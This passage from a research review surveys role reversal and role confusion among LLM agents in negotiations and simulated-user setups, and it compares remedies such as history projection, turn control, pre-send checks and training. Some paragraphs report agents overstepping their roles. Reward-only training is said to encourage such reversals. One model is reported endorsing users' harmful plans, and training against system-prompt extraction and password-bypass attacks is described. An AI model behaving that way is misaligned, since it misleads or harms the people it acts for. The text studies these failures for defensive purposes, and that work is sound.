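Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to prevent role reversals, which tend to start late in a conversation, by repeating the role every few turns, but this backfired. Their program edited the agent's latest message in its own history, adding the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and then the description of its role.

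The agents began to write the heading themselves and send it to their partners. One customer agent told the hotel agent that its reservation for Room 103 was confirmed and asked what else it could help with. It then added the heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

The placement of the reminder probably explains much of this. The program had added it to the end of the agent's own messages, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their text. The agent would therefore be likely to end its next message with a reminder too, after it had already written the part that needed the reminder. The role field also has the agent state its role in its own reply, but before the message.

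Shekkizhar and colleagues say the reminders often increased role confusion, but they give no rates. Their result is a good reason not to edit reminders into an agent's messages, but it is weaker evidence against reminders in general.

*ContextEcho* had more success with a reminder placed in its own short exchange. In long coding sessions, the researchers inserted two user messages, each followed by a scripted acknowledgement from the assistant. One message restated the assistant's identity, and the other demonstrated the desired kind of answer. This restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured, and they detected no decline in the effect over the stretches they tested.

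This is limited evidence about role reversal. Control exchanges suggested that part of the benefit came from a general reset of the model's manner, not from the identity reminder specifically. The reminder also moved models back towards their default behavior, which a customer agent has to resist. A better test for negotiations would put the customer's role in a separate system message before turn 6 and give a comparison group a neutral message of equal length. If fading instructions cause late reversals, only the role message should prevent them.

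### Giving each agent its own view of the history

*SPASM* (April 2026) changes neither the prompt nor the reply. Its method, egocentric context projection, changes the labels on the history so that each agent sees its own turns as its own. It works like this:

1. The program stores each turn with the name of its speaker, such as client or adviser, and without any chat label.
2. Before an agent speaks, the program makes a copy in which that agent's turns carry the label SELF and the other agent's turns carry the label PARTNER.
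3. The agent reads this copy and writes the next turn as SELF.
4. The program stores the new turn under the speaker's name and makes a new copy for the other agent.

In the copy for agent $i$, a turn by speaker $s$ gets the label

$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{if } s \neq i \end{cases}$$

For a history of $t$ turns, in which speaker $s_k$ said the words $c_k$, agent $i$ reads

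$$V_t^{(i)} = \big((\phi_i(s_1), c_1), \ldots, (\phi_i(s_t), c_t)\big)$$

The words and their order stay the same, and only the labels depend on the reader. The first three turns of *SPASM*'s conversation about money would look like this, with each turn shortened:

| Stored speaker | Words | Client's copy | Adviser's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | "What would you like to talk about today?" | PARTNER | SELF |
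| Client | "I've been feeling a bit overwhelmed with financial planning" | SELF | PARTNER |
| Adviser | "Maybe start with the basics" | PARTNER | SELF |

The client speaks next. In its copy of the history, SELF has money worries and PARTNER gives advice, so a natural continuation would be something like "I don't even know what I spend each month." With the shared history, the client suggested making a budget instead.

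*SPASM* compared these separate views with plain concatenation, keeping the personas, models and settings the same and changing only how the program built the history. Role reversals fell from 9–82% of conversations with concatenation to none with separate views. No other remedy in this section has such a clear result.

It is unclear which conversations people checked. According to the paper's text, they read every conversation with projection and a random 50 per pairing without it. According to the caption of the results table, they checked only the conversations that a judge model had flagged. If the caption is right, they would have missed any reversals that the judge missed.

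The caption can't be right about plain concatenation, because people found more reversals than the judge flagged in eight of the nine pairings, which would be impossible if they had read only flagged conversations. In one pairing, the judge flagged 4% of conversations and people found reversals in 12%. The text is therefore more likely to be right about both conditions. Even if the caption were right about projection, people could have missed a few reversals, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 82%.

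Projection had a smaller effect on persona drift. The researchers measured drift in three ways for each of three models, and one of the nine results showed no reliable change. This fits the distinction between role confusion and persona drift, since an agent can know which party it is and still gradually lose its character.

### Why projection isn't enough

Mismatched labels can't be the whole cause of role reversal, since each agent in the echoing study already had its own version of the history. The code for the failed reminders found an agent's latest message by searching that agent's history for the label "assistant", which shows that each agent's own turns were labeled "assistant" in its history. This is equivalent to projection, so projection would not have prevented the Room 103 conversation.

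The agents' prompts might explain some of the difference between the two studies. *SPASM*'s client prompt includes the line "You are a real human", describes a particular person with a job, a mood and a reason for the conversation, and asks for replies of one to three sentences. The hotel customer's prompt has an ambiguous title and a scoring formula.

*SPASM*'s prompts alone can't explain its success, because up to 82% of conversations had reversals when it used the same prompts with plain concatenation. But the prompts may work well with correct labels. Researchers could test this by giving the hotel customer a human identity and a reason to travel. If reversals remained common, the bargaining or the hotel's service language would be a more likely cause than the prompt.

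### Choosing the next speaker

The program that connects the agents can also use adjacency pairs to control turns. Nonomura and Mori tested this in December 2024 with four agents playing characters in a murder mystery. They generated 50 ten-turn conversations under each of three rules:

| Rule | Who speaks next |
|---|---|
| Equal turns | Everyone speaks once per round, in random order |
| Self-selection | The agent that gives its contribution the highest importance |
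| Adjacency pairs | The agent to whom the last speaker addressed a question or other first part; if there is none, self-selection |

GPT-4 then flagged turns that disrupted the conversation, for example by ignoring a question or contradicting an earlier statement. Conversations had from one to eight such turns under the first two rules in the table, but usually close to one with adjacency pairs. The researchers also awarded points for sharing clues and making deductions, and scores centred on about 8 with adjacency pairs and 4 under the other rules.

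In one conversation that used self-selection without the pairs, a character named Kozue asked questions for five turns in a row. Her agent kept rating its own contributions as the most important, so nobody else got a chance to answer.

The adjacency-pair rule chooses the next speaker. It also identifies the kind of first part, such as a yes/no question, and adds a note to the next agent's prompt that a response is due. The experiment introduced speaker selection and the prompt note together, so it can't show how much each helped.

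The note is more relevant to role reversal between two agents, because their program already tracks who speaks next. After the hotel agent asked whether to proceed with the booking, the program could have told the customer agent to answer yes or no, or to ask a question that would help it decide. The instruction would have come exactly where the Room 103 customer went wrong. But Nonomura and Mori did not measure role reversal, and their characters had similar roles, since each was a suspect who could both ask and answer questions.

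The improvement was also incomplete, since agents still ignored about 40 questions across the 50 conversations with adjacency pairs. Ignoring some of them may have been good play, such as when a character with a secret about a lipstick changed the subject to a ring. The authors also scored the clues and deductions themselves, which could have favored their method.

This kind of turn control depends on recognising whom a speaker is addressing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) found that language models predicted the next speaker in recorded meetings better than people did, but even a model with access to sound and video was worse than people at identifying the addressee. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes that when a speaker addresses nobody in particular,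 the earlier turns don't determine who should speak next. A program then needs another rule, such as Nonomura and Mori's importance ratings.

### Checking turns before sending them

A judge model can also check each reply before the partner sees it, and have the agent write another if it has left its role. In ChatDev, Yang and colleagues found that this lowered the share of tasks with overstepping from 42.67% to 15.25%, a bigger improvement than examples produced. However, it took 35% longer than the ordinary system and used 36% more tokens, while examples had made the work faster. The software the agents wrote was also no better than with examples.

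Negotiating agents have a stronger reason to use checks, because a single bad turn can commit a client to a purchase. A check can also stop one agent's mistake from influencing the other. *ATC* (2026) argues that prompts and fixed workflows do not verify whether each output suits its agent's role, and that other agents may treat an unsuitable output as valid once it enters their shared history. In its pilot study, agents that left their own roles often moved towards another agent's role, so a checker could look specifically for turns that fit the partner's role.

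For the hotel customer, the checker could identify who could deliver what the message promises. It would reject "I can include breakfast" but allow "Can you include breakfast?" Judges make mistakes, so some reversals would still get through. A false alarm would do less harm here than in a measurement of role reversal, because the agent would usually only have to replace one message unnecessarily.

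Another safeguard limits what agents can do, regardless of what they say. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the operating system separates the roles of planner, executor and verifier, so no single agent can read the full requirements, edit the work and also certify the result.

The hotel experiment had a similar separation, since only the hotel agent could make a booking, but the customer agent still slipped out of its role and the hotel agent booked the room anyway. A stricter system would let the booking go through only after the customer agent had accepted the terms with its own tool. In the Room 103 conversation, the customer agent could still have reversed roles or accepted a bad price, but its confused message alone would not have cost the client money.

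### Which remedy for which cause

The right remedy depends on what makes an agent lose its role. The table matches each proposed cause with the remedies that address it most directly.

| Proposed cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in a shared history | Projection | Reversals fell from 9–82% to none in *SPASM* |
| The habit of helping | A role field; examples in the prompt | The rate was 9% with a role field in GPT and Sonnet models; examples reduced overstepping in software teams |
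| Fading instructions | A role field; separate reminders | No test shows whether either prevents late reversals in negotiations |
| One agent's slip leading to another | Checks before sending; projection | Checks reduced overstepping in software teams, but nobody has isolated their effect on the loop |
| Losing track of who owes an answer | Notes that say what kind of turn is due | Fewer disrupted turns in murder mysteries, where nobody measured role reversal |

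Projection appears twice because *SPASM* proposes that correct labels also make an agent less likely to copy its partner's slips. The role field appears twice because it could work either by opposing the habit of helping or by keeping the role close to the reply, and the 9% result doesn't show which.

A developer should fix the role labels in the conversation history first, since this takes almost no effort and no prompt in *SPASM* compensated for wrong labels. For negotiations, a role field is the best-supported next step. Checks are most worthwhile before an agent commits its client to something. None of these measures removes the model's habit of helping, which would require changing its weights.

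## Training that keeps roles in place

Researchers were already training dialogue models to avoid role confusion before ChatGPT existed, but some of their methods made the confusion worse. Later projects have trained models to write users' messages or to stay in character, with better results. Almost none of this work involves two agents with opposed roles.

### Recognising a speaker and speaking in role

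In 2022, Shuster and colleagues tried several ways to stop BlenderBot from mistaking its identity in the fantasy game, which it did in 6.45% of its turns. Most of the methods relied on a speaker classifier, a separate model that reads the scene, the conversation so far and a new line, then picks the character most likely to have said it. The classifier was right 84% of the time when choosing among 427 characters. It could also judge unfinished lines, so it could catch a mistake partway through a sentence.

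These were the main methods:

- **Re-ranking.** BlenderBot drafts several replies, and the classifier picks the one that best fits the character. A more thorough version also checks the drafts at some points while BlenderBot is writing them.
- **Unlikelihood training.** Ordinary training makes the right words more probable. This method also makes words less probable if they lead the classifier to name the wrong character.
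- **Multi-objective training.** BlenderBot learns to identify who said a line as well as to write replies.
- **Repeated attention to the profile.** BlenderBot normally draws on its whole input as it writes each word. With this method, it then goes over a short extract again, containing its character's description and the names of both characters.

| Method | Turns with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
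|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Re-ranking of finished replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Re-ranking during writing as well | 4.27% | 33.7% |
| Unlikelihood training on the worst word | 7.13% | 39.4% |
| Unlikelihood training on every offending word | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Multi-objective training | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Repeated attention to the profile | 4.82% | 28.4% |
| Repeated attention and re-ranking of finished replies | 2.23% | 14.7% |
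| Human players | 1.34% | 5.0% |

The best combination cut mistakes by about two-thirds, to 2.23% of turns. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the same model made mistakes in 4.07% of turns with the more thorough re-ranking, which should have reduced them.

The benefit of repeated attention depended on which text BlenderBot attended to again. When the version with the longer input attended again to its whole input, including the dialogue, it stayed in character no better than before, according to the classifier. That version had always had the profile in its input, so the problem was probably that the profile had too little influence on its replies.

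Unlikelihood training probably failed because, as Shuster and colleagues suggest, it penalised some words but left many others that could lead to a similar mistake. For example, a model playing a guest might learn not to call itself a thief but still say it has come to steal the silver.

The failure of multi-objective training is more surprising, because BlenderBot learned to pick the right speaker 87% of the time yet mistook its own identity more often than before. Its original internal representations already contained much of the necessary information. When Shuster and colleagues trained only a few added layers on those representations, the layers identified the speaker 71% of the time.

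Identifying who said a line is a different task from writing a reply, because the finished line contains words that point to its speaker. The extra training rewarded BlenderBot for matching a thief's line to the thief, but it did not make that line less probable when BlenderBot was playing the guest. A reasoning model can have the same problem, as when o3 correctly called itself a customer agent and then wrote a supplier's proposal. Re-ranking makes better use of speaker recognition, because the classifier chooses which reply BlenderBot sends.

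### Learning the user's side

Post-training mostly teaches a model to write an assistant's turns. In October 2025, Naous and colleagues trained models to write the user's turns instead:

1. They started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates.
2. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. Models given every detail merely repeated them.
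3. Each conversation became several training examples, one for each message from the user and one for the point where the user left.
4. Two base versions of Llama, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned to predict the user's next message, or a special marker if the user left.

If $g$ is the user's goal, $u_k$ the user's message number $k$ and $a_k$ the assistant's reply to it, training on a conversation with $K$ user messages minimises

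$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \log P(u_k \mid g, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

where $u_{K+1}$ is the marker for leaving. Assistant training can use the same conversations but predicts $a_k$. The model therefore gets its practice in asking and requesting instead of answering and helping. Steering pushes an assistant towards the user's role only while it writes, whereas this training changes the model itself.

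The table compares these models with prompted assistants and with an 8-billion-parameter model that another team trained on users' messages. In the role test, the assistant asks the simulated user to answer its own multiple-choice question. In the goal test, the assistant suggests a different subject, and the simulated user should decline.

| Test | Prompted assistants | Trained, 1 billion | Trained, 8 billion | Other team's model |
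|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the user's role | 39–80% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| Keeps to its own goal | 55–89% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Leaves at the right point (score out of 100) | 1–15 | 57 | 64 | 21 |

The trained models left the user's role in only 2% to 9% of conversations, compared with about 20% to 60% for prompted assistants.

However, a simulated user could pass the role test by saying something irrelevant, because a reply fails only if it contains one or two of the possible answers. The test also covers only one reply, whereas reversals in negotiations began at turn 7.6 on average. The training may not have prepared the models for conversations of that length. Its 343,951 conversations yielded 1,047,930 examples, or about three each, which means the average user wrote only about two messages.

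A model trained this way can also lack the skills a customer agent needs. It has learned to write like ChatGPT users, most of whom were not bargaining. Zhou and colleagues found that such models had trouble following complex instructions.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tried to improve on this method by adding reasoning. After training on human conversations, their models learned from a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulated user writes a similar private thought before each message. Like a role field, the thought gives the model a chance to establish which role it is playing before it writes the message.

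Phan and colleagues then had their models practise 13 kinds of realistic behavior with a customer-support agent, such as keeping a preference hidden or changing the requirements. A model earned more reward if the behavior came at a suitable point and fitted the facts of the case, and lost reward if it described the behavior instead of showing it. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 on a test of how closely simulated users resemble real ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. They report no count of role reversals.

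### What better simulated users do for assistants

A simulated user's habit of helping can also affect assistants trained with that user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) measured this effect by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model after training on user messages from WildChat.

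In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At every turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, so that training made no clear difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-like simulator to the untrained assistant 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57% of the time.

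The assistant trained with the prompted simulator had apparently become good at serving that simulator. Judge models gave it 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the prompted simulator but 72.9 with the human-like one. The other assistant scored 88.7 with the prompted simulator and 82.5 with the human-like one.

Giving the prompted simulator a personality, such as an impatient one, and starting with a real user's message both helped, but not enough to close the gap. A larger prompted simulator brought no clear improvement, but a larger simulator trained on users' messages produced a better assistant. This suggests that the prompted simulators were limited by their behavior rather than their ability.

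Phan and colleagues found a similar benefit in October 2026. They trained one agent with their simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine simulated users that were new to both agents. The agent trained with their simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. The comparison involved no people, so it is weaker evidence than the May study about how the agents would serve real users.

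Phan and colleagues also report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks when leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when real people did. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the newer agent being better at the tasks.

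A simulated user can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator assesses each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Assistants trained on these assessments did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores.

These studies are about how well assistants serve users. They give no evidence on whether an assistant trained with a human-like user is less likely to take the user's role, or more likely to correct a partner that takes the assistant's role.

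### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Models that learn from recorded conversations copy what other speakers did. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own turns, and training makes the turns that earn a high reward more likely. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train Llama 3.1 8B to play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner.

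Simulated patients had a habit of recovering from depression after a few kind words. To discourage this, a judge model compared each line with the character's background $P$ and gave a reward of 1 if they were consistent and 0 if not. A conversation's score is the average over the character's $T$ lines:

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is line $t$ and $J$ is the judge's verdict. Abdulhai and colleagues compared this training with two methods that learn from a fixed set of conversations. Supervised training imitates the lines in the set, and KTO learns from lines labelled as good or bad.

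| Role | Before training | Supervised training | KTO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Student | 82% | 83% | 59% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 56% | 34% | 90% |

Reinforcement learning was the only method that clearly helped with all three roles, and its scores stayed high in conversations of up to 60 lines. It may have worked better because the model got feedback on its own mistakes. The supervised model learned from every conversation in the set, including the inconsistent ones. That can't fully explain its low score in the patient role, because it scored only 56% while the patients it imitated averaged about 73%.

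These scores measure persona consistency, which is different from keeping a role. In one conversation from before the training, Deborah, a community liaison from West Virginia, chatted with Emilia, who talked about the scenery around Duluth. After Deborah mentioned her job, Emilia began calling herself a community liaison too and said she found solace in Duluth's parks. Deborah then repeated Emilia's sentence word for word.

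The judge marked Deborah's line as inconsistent only because she doesn't live in Duluth. If both characters had lived in the same town, Deborah could have kept repeating Emilia's lines without losing any reward.

The judge could miss many role reversals because it read each line without the rest of the conversation. "Yes, that works for me" could be a customer's acceptance or a clerk's, depending on the line before it. While generating the conversations, Abdulhai and colleagues also replaced turns in which an agent forgot its role, so the clearest cases may never have reached the judge.

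The reward can also fall when a patient's mood gradually improves for a good reason, just as it can when a patient recovers at once. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. A customer agent has to change its position during a negotiation, so a reward for consistency could help it stay in its role but also keep it from compromising.

A judge used to train against role reversal would need the whole conversation and a different question, such as whether the turn offers something that only the partner can provide. This reward would allow a customer to raise its bid from $120 to $140 but not to offer the room.

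### When training causes role confusion

A reward for one kind of behavior can create role confusion as a side effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, wanted to stop models from siding too readily with users who describe a personal conflict. Their method has the model consider the other people involved:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the conflict affects.
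2. The model drafts several answers, some of them from those people's perspectives.
3. The frozen copy plays each of these people and the user, and accepts or vetoes each answer on their behalf.
4. The model learns to prefer answers that everyone accepted to answers that someone vetoed.

The method achieved its main purpose, which was to stop Qwen3 8B from endorsing users' harmful plans. Among replies that took a clear position on such plans, the share endorsing them fell from 52% to 3% after training. But the trained model also began to answer as a character in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. If a user wrote, "I'm going to read my sister's diary," the model might have replied as the sister. It did something like this in 26.7% of its replies to harmful plans and 3.4% of its replies to general requests for advice.

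This is role confusion but not role reversal, because the sister isn't part of the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective was responsible. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training and $\pi$ the model during training. For an answer $y$ to a message $x$, this measures how much more probable training has made the answer:

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

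If $y^+$ is a preferred answer of $n$ tokens and $y^-$ a rejected one, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big) - \frac{\alpha}{n} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the expression in brackets into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. The main term widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The last term, with weight $\alpha$, makes the words of the preferred answer more probable in themselves. Role confusion increased with this weight:

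| Weight $\alpha$ | Replies as a character in the story | Endorsement of users who asked for advice (people: 53%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 10.0% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 12.9% | 33% |

This may be because some of the preferred answers were in another person's voice, since the model had drafted some answers from other people's perspectives. The last term would then teach the model to copy the voice along with the advice.

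Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 and added a second training stage. In this stage, the model wrote new answers, and the frozen copy sorted them by whether an assistant or someone in the story seemed to be speaking. The model then learned to prefer the assistant's voice. This reduced role confusion from 26.7% to 4.9% for harmful plans and from 3.4% to 0.6% for advice.

The second stage is probably the closest thing to a tested training method against role reversal in current chat models. A developer could adapt it by having a customer agent write several replies to a hotel's offer, then training the agent to prefer those that speak for the customer. This needs no human labels or stronger teacher, but the model's frozen copy must be able to tell whether a reply speaks for the customer or the hotel.

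The side effect should also concern developers who train models on simulated dialogues. When *SPASM* gave both agents a shared history, up to 82% of the conversations contained a role reversal. A model trained on those conversations would learn from many examples of clients giving advice to their advisers.

### Making role labels easier to learn

To make models less dependent on shortcuts, such as a message's nearness to the beginning, Wang and colleagues trained them with altered position numbers. Their method leaves a gap of size $d$ between the system message and the user's message, so that token number $i$ gets the position

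$$p_i = \begin{cases} i & \text{in the system message} \\ i + d & \text{in the user's message} \end{cases}$$

The words keep their order within each message. With a shift of $d = 512$, for example, a user's message that would have started at position 9 starts at position 521. All its tokens are then far from the system message, and the model can learn during training that this distance marks a change of speaker.

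After training with the gap, Llama 3 8B resisted 62% of attempts to extract its secret instructions, up from 33%. Its resistance to attempts to make it grant access without the right password rose only from 33% to 37%, and its resistance to an easier set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Its accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of the 98% it reached without the gap.

Better training examples helped more than the gap did. When Wang and colleagues added examples with the contents of the system and user messages swapped, the model resisted 96% of the extraction attempts and 72% of the attempts to gain access, even without the gap. The gap was still useful with these examples because it made the model less dependent on having its task at the very beginning.

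Two agents in conversation mainly need to tell "user" from "assistant", a distinction Wang and colleagues didn't test. These labels alternate, so a gap after every message would add up and push later messages thousands of positions away from the instructions. Wang and colleagues mention an alternative from other researchers that adds a role signal to every token. This could mark each party's words throughout a negotiation, however often the speakers alternate.

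### Training for opposed roles

No published study appears to have trained agents on conversations with opposed roles and then measured role reversal. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested prompts and reply formats, and *SPASM* changed how the program presents the conversation history.

The swapped examples suggest that a developer could train a model to keep its role by using each good negotiation twice, once with the buyer's turns labelled "assistant" and once with the seller's. The model would learn to write "Yes, please book it" in one copy and "Shall I book it?" in the other. Because both copies contain the same words, the model would have to use the labels and its instructions, rather than the politeness or content of the messages, to determine which side to write.

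Reinforcement learning could then give the agent practice in longer negotiations, but rewarding it only for good deals would not be enough. The customer agent that offered to include a backup camera in its own car purchase got $1,000 off, so this reward would have encouraged the role reversal. The agent that told the hotel "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" had already booked its room below its price limit, so the reversal would not have reduced its reward. The agent would also need a separate reward on each turn for saying something that suits its role.

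A fair test would use a kind of negotiation absent from the training. For example, researchers could train agents on negotiations over hotels and cars, then test them on buying and selling industrial supplies. They should also check that the agents can still make counter-offers, repeat the other side's terms and draft contracts for the other side to sign, because an agent that refused to do these things could avoid every role reversal but would negotiate poorly.
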